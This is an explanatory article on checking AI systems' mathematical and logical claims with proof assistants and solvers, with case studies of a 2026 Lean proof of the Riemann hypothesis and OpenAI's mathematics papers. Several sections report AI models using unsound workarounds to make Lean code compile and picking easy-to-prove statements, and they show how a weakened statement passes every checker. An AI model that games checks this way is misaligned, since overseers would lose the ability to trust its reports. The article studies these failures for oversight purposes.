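# Checking the claims of AI systems with proof checkers and logic engines

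## What a machine-checked proof vouches for

A machine-checked proof is a proof that a computer program has checked and accepted. It is written in a formal language, which has exact rules for every sentence and every step. Mathematicians and engineers have worked with such proofs since the late 1960s, mostly where a human reader could easily miss a mistake. AI models began to write them in the 2020s, and by 2026 models were producing millions of lines of them.

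Formal proofs matter to people who oversee AI systems because a small conventional program can check them. This helps when a model's argument may be too long to read, or when nobody may have good reason to trust the model. But the program confirms only the formal statement, a sentence in a formal language that a person or machine first had to translate from the original claim. Much of the debate about these proofs concerns that translation.

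### From a claim to an accepted proof

The process starts with a claim in ordinary words, which a person or a model translates into a formal statement. The next step is to search for a proof of that statement. Finally, a checker accepts or rejects the proof.

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example of the translation. A problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, turned this into a few lines of formal code: let f be a function from non-negative integers to non-negative integers, assume that f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for all n, and derive "False". The English sentence doesn't mention a contradiction, so the model had to render "there is no such function" as "such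 a function leads to a contradiction". A translation is faithful if its formal statement means what the original text means, as this one does. Translation by an AI model is called autoformalization.

*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), defines a number n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. A proof that 3 is odd then consists of the number 1 and the calculation 3 = 2·1 + 1. Whether k is found by guessing, running a program or asking a language model, the checker only has to do the calculation.

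Checking is easier than finding for the same reason in larger cases. A formula with 50 yes-or-no variables has 2^50 possible assignments, about a million billion, and a search for one that makes the formula true may have to rule out a great many of them. Confirming a given assignment takes one pass through the formula. Checking a long proof takes no ingenuity, even when finding it did, because the checker only confirms that a rule of logic allows each step, given the earlier ones.

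So we don't need to trust the person or system that found the proof. The checker should reject an invalid proof whoever sent it, and a proof can be valid even if its source is careless or hostile. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) describes the reader as understanding a simple checking program instead of the proof. This helps only if the program is shorter than the proof, which has not always been true. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore about an early prover called NQTHM. Until someone used it to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have had less to read by checking the proofs directly.

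### Proof assistants, solvers and validators

A proof assistant is software in which people or models write statements and proofs as code. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians; Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are older. Most of a proof assistant is tools for building proofs. Bugs in these tools do little harm, because every proof has to pass through the kernel, the small part that decides whether a proof is valid. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's main kernel at about 8,000 lines. Mathlib, the Lean community's human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems, lets a new proof cite a known result instead of starting from the axioms. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code.

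An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to the field, uses factory scheduling as its running example. Each task's start time is a variable. The conditions are that each task waits until the previous task of its job has ended, no machine runs two tasks at once, and all tasks finish by a deadline. The solver returns a schedule or reports that none exists. To prove a claim, one adds its negation to the known conditions. If they cannot all hold together, the claim follows. Anyone can check a schedule against the conditions, but the answer that none exists cannot be checked this way. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) reports that the annual competition for solvers of formulas with only true-or-false variables has required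 a checkable certificate for such negative answers since 2013, because they were unreliable without one.

A plan validator does the corresponding job for plans. Planning researchers usually describe a problem in a language called PDDL, and the validator executes a candidate plan against that description. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, use an example with two passengers, two elevators and two floors. A passenger can enter an elevator only on the floor where it stands, and an elevator can move only while its door is closed. The validator checks that each action's conditions hold when the action starts, updates the facts, and then checks the final result against the goal. The validator should be far simpler than the planner that found the plan. That advantage shrinks when actions have durations and overlap, so Abdulaziz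 and Koller wrote a validator for such plans and proved in Isabelle that it does what the definition of a valid plan requires.

### Small kernels, untrusted code and automatic translation

The idea of a small trusted checker is about as old as proof assistants. N. G. de Bruijn created the first, Automath, in 1967, according to *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026). *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes two designs from those years. One stores the whole low-level proof so that a sceptic can write a separate checker and run it. Robin Milner could not do that at Stanford in 1972 because his machine had little more than a megabyte of memory. His next system, Edinburgh LCF, used the second design, which keeps only the theorems and discards the proofs. Its programming language ensured that only the rules of inference could produce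 a theorem. Isabelle still works like this.

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to software from strangers. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a computer that has to run a program from an unknown source. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, which is a specification (a formal statement of what a system, plan or answer must satisfy). The program's author sends a proof along with the program. The owner's machine uses the code and the policy to compute a logical formula whose truth guarantees safe execution, then checks that the proof proves this formula. If it does, the program can run at full speed with no further safety checks. If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. The owner has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the author. Researchers still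 use this approach. *Keel* (2026), for example, puts a checker of this kind, itself proved sound, inside an operating system.

In proof-carrying code, a person on the receiving side writes the specification. Autoformalization gives that job to a model as well. Researchers had tried neural translation into formal mathematics since 2018, and the survey *Thinking Machines* (2025) credits Wu and colleagues with the first systematic attempt using large language models. They had Codex translate 150 competition problems and checked the results by hand. It translated 38 of them (25.3%) perfectly. The most common fault, in 46 cases, was a mismatch between an informal concept, such as "the greatest possible value", and its formal counterpart. In 26 cases an assumption was missing or inconsistent. Only 20 translations had syntax or type errors, which a proof assistant detects automatically. Wu and colleagues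 still found the translations useful for training. A theorem-proving model trained on them solved 35.2% of a standard test set, up from 29.6%. A mistranslated problem can still serve as practice, but a proof of it doesn't establish that the original claim is true.

Formalizing by hand had been slow. Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalize and came to some 500,000 lines. Hales lists these milestones since:

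| Date | What AI systems formalized |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The prime number theorem (the company Math Inc.), with people stepping in whenever the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | Large parts of a topology textbook (Josef Urban), 130,000 lines in two weeks |
| March 2026 | The sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions (Math Inc.), about 500,000 lines before pruning |
| May 2026 | A large part of 26 mathematics textbooks (a group at Meta) |
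| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic), 13 million lines in 11 days; a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (OpenAI) |

### How an accepted claim can still be false

Pollack divides belief in a checked proof into two questions, whether the formal statement is a theorem and what that statement means. A machine can answer the first but not the second, which requires comparing the formal statement with a claim in ordinary language. Claims about the physical world also depend on whether their assumptions hold. An accepted claim can therefore be false because the formal statement is not a theorem (K), because it does not match the intended claim (S), or because an assumption about the world is false (W).

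K is an error in which the checker accepts something that is not a proof. The fault may lie in the kernel, the compiler, the hardware or the logic itself. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a case from July 2026.

S is an error in the statement. The checker confirms a formal statement that does not match the original claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily this can happen. Fermat's Last Theorem says that for n of 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The post writes this in one line of Lean with a, b and c as "natural numbers", and the line compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error would be discovered because no proof of the statement could pass the checker. An error that makes the statement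 easier to prove would not be exposed this way. Freer and Subramanian point to a Mathlib lemma on the derivative of xᵖ that needs no conditions on x or p, because Lean assigns the derivative the value 0 wherever no derivative exists. The square root has no derivative at x = 0, but the lemma still gives it one.

Ordinary software can also swap one statement for another. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) tested an SMT solver called Sundance that silently ignored some commands in its input files. Sundance produced a valid proof about a different problem, and a checker that had been proved correct accepted it. The paper concludes that a proof "certifies the solver's reading of the input".

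W is an error about the world. The proof is sound and the statement is the right one to prove, but an assumption in it is untrue. A proof about real effects depends on a world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves, and Pollack notes that no such model is complete. An elevator plan can pass the validator and fail in the building because a door jams. There is some evidence on how much this matters in practice. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three distributed systems, programs that run across many machines, whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results, according to the paper's abstract, which Jones (2017) posted to a mailing list in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Faria (2017), in a reply under the same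 title, quotes the paper as finding the bugs in the specifications, in the auxiliary tools and in the code that joined the proved parts to everything else, but none in the proved protocols.

The three kinds of error give a simple bound. If the checker is right, the statement means what the claim means and the assumptions hold, then the claim is true. Every false claim that gets accepted must therefore involve at least one of K, S and W, and so

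P(accepted and false) ≤ P(K) + P(S) + P(W).

This holds even if the errors are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the checker errs once in 100,000 claims, 4% of the translations are unfaithful, and a world assumption fails in 3% of cases. Then at most 7.001% of claims are both accepted and false. Making the checker ten times as reliable lowers this ceiling to 7.0001%, while halving the translation errors lowers it to 5.001%. Theorems in pure mathematics assume nothing about the world, so for them the ceiling would be 4.001%.

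An overseer usually wants a slightly different number, the share of false claims among those the checker accepted. The same bound holds if all the probabilities refer to accepted claims only, but the rate of mistranslation may differ between accepted claims and all translations. Checking removes statements that a mistranslation has made false, like the one-line Fermat, but lets through those it has made easy to prove. A system that keeps trying until something passes will accumulate these easy statements.

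### Convenient statements and missing explanations

The mistranslations so far have been honest mistakes. A model under pressure to produce an accepted proof may also settle on a statement because it can prove it. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Freer and Subramanian observe that language models find workarounds that make Lean code compile even when the workarounds are unsound. People do similar things. Paulson complains of computer-security proofs in which researchers modelled the system in a dubious way to favour the result they wanted. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, sorts proofs into honest and malicious, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the malicious ones.

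The manual's remedy is to have a person write the formal statement in a trusted file beforehand, so that the prover can't choose it. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura gives a toy example in which the solver must supply a number called "large" and prove that it is greater than 37. The solution is 38, which fully satisfies the formal statement even though the name may suggest a larger number. The remedy therefore guards against a substituted statement, but the person who wrote the file is still responsible for what it says.

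A checked proof also gives little evidence about whether the written argument that came with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true fact, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is proved, but the written argument is still wrong, and a reader who thought Lean had checked that argument would be misled. Bastounis and colleagues therefore distinguish finding some formal proof of a given statement from the much harder task of faithfully translating a whole text, including its argument.

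A correct proof may not explain anything. Pollack treats explanation as informal work that doesn't affect whether a proof is correct but helps readers understand what the formal theorem means. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), believes results that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Such trust may be enough for an overseer who only needs to know whether a claim is true, but it is not enough for one who has to judge what would happen if the claim changed a little.

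### Oversight leverage

Oversight leverage is how much an overseer can rely on an untrusted system's work compared with how much the overseer must inspect. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) quotes N. G. de Bruijn, who had something like this in mind in 1991 when he wrote that referees of such papers "need not bother about correctness". Referees must still inspect parts of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to support the original claim. Apart from the checker and any assumptions about the world, Pollack has the reader inspect only the formal statement, the assumptions the proof leaves open, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. The reader can skip the intermediate lemmas.

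Each use of a checker should be judged by whether the proof shrinks what people must trust or only moves it elsewhere, most likely into the translation. Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the ideal, because Anthropic's proof has 13 million lines but the statement fits on one line on top of Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, leaves more to trust. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of it in 2026, and Xena counts around 5,600 lines of definitions behind the statement, in a library that AI wrote. The post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. That is evidence against some mistakes, though not against a definition loose enough to let extra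 groups in. A wrongly defined group would normally leave a genuine one off the list, which would make the theorem false and unprovable.

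## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from a well-understood set of "trivial" zeros, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2. This conjecture is called the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, and if Riemann was right, the count of primes up to any given size stays as close as it can to its expected value. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and for more than 160 years nobody could prove it.

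On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note but no ordinary paper. Volunteers who unpacked the archive counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The archive's five final theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four statements of the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in arithmetic progressions. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

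### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it. They are in the same Xena post as the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers the four questions in order.

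Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Mathlib already contained a definition called RiemannHypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted, and Alpöge's theorem uses it. The definition takes two lines of code. For every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

The condition with n excludes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on (n starts at 0, hence the n + 1). The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the one point where the zeta function is infinite, because Lean has to give the function some value even there. As further evidence that the statement is strong enough, Maier mentions that the proof, together with an existing formalization, yields Robin's inequality, which concerns the sum of a number's divisors and is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. An accidentally weakened version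 of the hypothesis would probably not have been enough to derive it.

Elsewhere, the code and the words can easily fail to match. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website, written by instances of an AI model, whose 26 Lean files were checked using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved.

The next step is to compile the code. To compile a library, Lean works through its files and builds the low-level proofs for the kernel, so a library that fails to compile proves nothing yet. On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Sutherland (2026) also records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Mathlib files involved were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. By the next day, dozens of people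 had compiled the library and obtained the same export, a single file that contains the finished proof. Compiling runs the author's code, which could in principle delete files or tamper with results. One group therefore repeated the build in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and got the same export.

The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. A library can compile and contain a theorem called "riemannHypothesis" without proving the Riemann hypothesis, because one of its files may have redefined a term or added a convenient axiom. Theorem-comparison tools such as comparator guard against this by checking the submitted code against a trusted "challenge file", which imports only Mathlib and has a placeholder where the proof should go. The tools compare both the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, and they reject a proof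 that uses axioms outside a permitted list. The submitted code must not be able to modify the challenge file, because it could then change the statement to be proved.

The community wrote the challenge file for the Riemann proof and ran two independent tools, comparator and the comparison mode of a checker called con-leche. Both showed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms: that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that one can treat equivalent objects as a single object.

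Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the usual protection is to run several checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. The official kernel and lean4lean, a separate checker, both replayed every file and accepted all of them. Two more checkers, con-leche and nanoda, which is written in the programming language Rust, accepted the whole export. The export is 61.6 gigabytes of inert data, so a checker can read it without running any of Alpöge's code. Con-leche and its Rust counterpart, con-ron, come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

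The certificate came out before all the checks had finished. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that this run was still unfinished on the morning of 22 November, as were the kernel stages of the full comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that ship with Lean could not process the export because they did not support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. Still, no checker rejected the proof, and the unfinished runs were repeating work that other programs had already done.

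Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks using Alpöge's published archive. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that on 21 November all 175,187 modules (files) compiled, the five theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted every module. Nanoda then checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, lemmas and the like) on which the theorems depend and found no errors. Rubinstein published the scripts and a dated log so that others could repeat the work.

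Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude also wrote con-leche and its soundness proof, under Breitner's close supervision. So a version of the model that wrote the Riemann hypothesis proof also helped to check it. An overseer who suspected the model would want at least one check that didn't involve it. This is easy to arrange, because the export is public and Sutherland lists the few commands a person needs to type. Lean4lean is also a multi-year project of a human researcher, Mario Carneiro.

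### How much people had to read

The Riemann hypothesis proof requires about as little human checking as a proof can. A reader who trusts Mathlib needs to read only the two-line definition, because the proof checker verified the other 17 million lines.

A reader who doesn't trust Mathlib must also check its definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers, and everything those definitions depend on. In Sutherland's logs, Con-leche counted 51,692 declarations in the export of the challenge file, which covers all five statements and everything beneath them, and 1,468,418 in the export of the proof. A sceptic who read the whole foundation, including the lemmas, would therefore read roughly 3.5% of what the machine checked. That is still too much for one person to read casually, but Mathlib's reviewers had already reviewed it for a library that thousands of other theorems use. A mistake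 in its basic definitions would probably cause problems in other theorems.

Who wrote the statement matters more than these ratios. Mathlib's contributors had defined the hypothesis before Claude produced the proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not choose a more convenient version. The lack of a paper also helped. Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no written argument from which the Lean proof could differ, so only the Lean statement had to be compared. The theorem also assumes nothing about the physical world. Of the three kinds of error, K and W were therefore very unlikely or absent, and checking for S meant reading a famous sentence, which many number theorists could do for themselves.

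Another announcement on the same day illustrates how slow it is to check a proof by reading it, compared with the one day it took to certify a proof that nobody could read. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written in ordinary mathematical prose, without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months without settling whether it was right. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, found with the help of AI models.

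The human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a similar history. Andrew Wiles presented it in June 1993. Two months into the refereeing, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. The final version was 129 pages long.

### What the checking cost

Checking millions of lines takes little reading but a lot of computing. For example, Anthropic's successful run to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that summer used about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output, as the company announced in September. Over 11 days from 7 August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel on Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements so that each agent can see what still needs a proof. Earlier attempts without the platform had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

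Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Comparator confirmed that this line matches Mathlib's statement of the theorem. Claude wrote the statements of all 29,511 theorems leading up to it. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. That review was meant to save work, since a human overseer can skip the intermediate theorems.

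Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. He put them in a sandbox on his own computer, tried to compile them and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about its work until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even there, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, as Buzzard recounts in Xena's *FLT* (2026). He then ran comparator, and the proof passed.

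The company whose work Buzzard was checking also supplied the computer. Nobody has suggested that this affected the result, and the code is public. But whoever controls a machine can in principle falsify the output of a checker running on it, so an overseer checking a less cooperative subject would need their own hardware.

The Riemann library was larger still. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that compiling it took about 21 hours on a high-end cloud machine. Only one person had to do this, because everyone else could check the exported file. Checking it with con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and used about 50 gigabytes of memory. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads. The person who made the export does not have to be trustworthy, because an altered file would either fail the check or still contain a valid proof of the statement in the challenge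 file, as with Necula's tampered programs.

A much shorter version soon made the proof even easier to check. Volunteers had first tried to shrink the library with tools that delete unused code, but they could remove about 8% at most, and their trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof that he had made with colleagues and Claude. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Jay reports that an ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the new version in one to two hours if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

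The rewritten proof leaves far less for a computer to check, but it ends in the same five theorems, word for word, so nobody had to vet a new statement. Rubinstein's group compiled the compact edition's 794 modules and ran comparator in its strictest mode, which compares the statements with the challenge file and then runs six kernels. After five hours all six had accepted the proof, including the two official ones that had still been checking the original when Maier wrote. Rubinstein's computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran the check in a sandbox and got the same result.

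### Attempts at a readable account

None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Two days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Torres collected other early reactions. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* thought that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the result to stand, but he thought mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean and that distilling the ideas would take years. Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results from that day by how "digested" they were. He placed the Riemann proof as the least digested and the only one that existed purely in Lean.

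Alpöge did have a prose version. He first said that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting it would be inappropriate. The following Monday he admitted that this figure was a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). It was actually about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge suspected that most of it was unnecessary. The shortened Lean proof supports his suspicion. Jay also reports an analysis of the original library, in which the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof and the rest builds the mathematical tools it needs, many of them new to Mathlib.

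Several mathematicians have started on a readable account of the proof. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), outlines the argument, which begins with an estimate for certain weighted sums over the primes. Over arbitrarily late stretches of the number line, from Y to Y^(3/2), the sums evaluated at a point x never rise much above the square root of x. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would affect the sums in a way that this bound rules out, so no such zero exists. The zeta function's symmetry pairs any zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so there are none on the left either, and all the non-trivial zeros must lie on the line.

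The second and third steps use methods well known to number theorists. Almost all the difficulty is in the estimate, which uses chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The number of links in a chain grows like √x. Maier reports that Alpöge credits this idea to Claude.

None of the readable accounts fully proves that estimate. Rubinstein wrote a working guide with Claude and two other AI systems, which had grown to 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms, but it proves none of these outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein and gives a short derivation from a single one-sided average over primes, but leaves out the arithmetic bound on which the derivation depends.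 By early December, people could follow how the Riemann hypothesis results from the estimate, but they still had to rely on the Lean code for the estimate itself. The proof has attracted a lot of interest, and a talk on it in Cambridge by the number theorist Jack Thorne packed the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Whether an overseer needs the explanation

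Mathematicians disagree about how much is missing when a proof has a certificate but no explanation. Hales cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science, and a Lean proof provides both. Friedman would not say he knows a Lean-checked result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem and wrote that the formal proof "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. His own project on the theorem, funded with £1 million over five years, includes a document in which people can explore the modern proof, and he doubted that Anthropic would make one. Anthropic doesn't think a formal proof should replace an exposition that people can understand, but it says formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up with what AI produces.

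Whether the certificate is enough for an overseer depends on what they want to do with the result. Someone who relies on one of the thousands of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis only needs to know that it holds, and the certificate is enough for that. They still need to read the exact statement, because the four generalized theorems cover only Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for broader families of functions. A result that assumes the hypothesis for one of those families is no more secure than before. Alpöge expects the method to extend further, but the certificate is not enough to judge whether he is right, because that requires somebody to understand the estimate.

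Certification makes it easier to find an explanation. Sernau's team could discard more than 99% of the original code and test the result against the same challenge file, without worrying that a simplification had broken the argument unnoticed. People who simplify an unchecked proof have to look for their own mistakes and the original author's at the same time.

An explanation can also help to show that the statement is right. Someone who follows the argument may notice that it works only because of an oddity in a definition, such as a value that Lean assigns at a point where the function is undefined. This would have added little for the Riemann hypothesis, since experts had already vetted the definition, but it would add much more when the model that wrote the proof also wrote the definitions.

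## OpenAI's mathematics papers and the code released with them

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that report solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. An unreleased model produced the results, and the manuscripts name only OpenAI as author. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, also from OpenAI, reports that each result took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI, whose model produced the results, also supplied the formal statements, whereas Mathlib's contributors had written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof.

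A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument, so the episode seems to suggest that the papers with code are more reliable. But three papers are a small sample, and a checker can only find errors in what the code states. In Proofs and Prompts, Friedman objects that people called the problems solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could check the solutions.

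### Code that proves a different theorem

Buzzard's post on Xena sets out the four questions to ask about Lean code and applies them to this release. According to the post, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Some of this code proves only intermediate results. It seems to Buzzard that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalizations.

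OpenAI wrote that it was sharing formalizations of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them. The risk is that readers will see a paper next to a folder of Lean code and assume that the code certifies the paper.

Buzzard's example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture. In commutative algebra, a local ring describes a geometric object near a single point. Its multiplicity is a whole number that measures how singular the point is, and at a smooth point it equals 1. In 1960 Christer Lech conjectured that the multiplicity e cannot fall when one passes from a local ring R to another local ring S that is "flat" over it, a technical condition meaning roughly that S varies over R without sudden jumps:

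e(R) ≤ e(S).

Paper 194 claims this for rings of every dimension and every characteristic, with no restriction on the residue field. The main theorem in the accompanying code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not Lech's conjecture. Buzzard calls that "already an impressive achievement".

The usual tools would not reveal the gap. The file with the formal statement is in a folder of challenge files for comparator. If comparator accepts the proof, this confirms only Corollary 5.4. Someone who knows both Lean and commutative algebra has to compare the file with the paper to find out that the corollary is not the main result. Until then, an overseer should treat the claim about Lech's conjecture like a claim in any unchecked paper. The checked corollary gives that claim little support, because a false theorem can have true corollaries.

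The 13% figure covers only code that plainly states something else, not any subtle mistakes in the other 250 or so statements. Buzzard had no reason to expect those statements to fail his tests, but when he wrote in November, nobody had run the tests systematically.

### Statements that are too strong or too easy

Buzzard's one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem is too strong because it lets a, b and c be 0. Requiring all three to be positive fixes this. Without that condition, every attempted proof would fail, and users would eventually realize that something is missing.

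An error in the opposite direction gives no such warning. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved. In the version he used, the conjecture is that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. A faithful formal statement would require p + q = n, but Karazoupis required p + q − n = 0.

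For ordinary integers the two conditions are equivalent. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The altered condition therefore requires only that p + q be at most n, and p = q = 3 satisfies it for every even n from 6 upwards. The trivial proof uses the standard definition of a prime and adds no axioms, and all six kernel checks in an online version of comparator accepted it.

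Karazoupis then tested the pair with exact arithmetic on 999,998 even numbers, up to two million. The sum was wrong for all of them except 6. Comparator gave no protection, and more kernels would not have helped, because the faulty part was the statement itself.

This shows that such an error can pass, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's release contains one. The error is easy to make because moving a term to the other side of an equation is normally harmless. One way to expose it is to try a specific case. The theorem is supposed to give two primes for n = 20, and the proof gives 3 and 3. This check works here because the proof names its primes. Many proofs show that something exists without constructing it, and then a reader can only examine the statement.

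Mathematicians can learn to read such statements fairly quickly. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor recommend a game that their group played. A language model writes a theorem in Lean twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and the players have to find the error. The guide's first example of a Lean statement is the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for real numbers a and b, with the conditions 0 ≤ a and 0 ≤ b. If a translator mistakenly added a third condition, a < 0, no numbers would meet all three, so Lean would accept a proof of the inequality and also of its negation. A trained reader can see an error like this in a two-line statement, but it is much harder to see in a long one.

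### Definitions that run to thousands of lines

Some theorems, such as Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, have no short formal statement yet because Mathlib lacks the concepts they use. The file that states the classification imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 files of Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library that contains the definitions. The reader only has to read the definitions the statement depends on, but these still take up about 5,600 lines, or some 110 pages at 50 lines a page.

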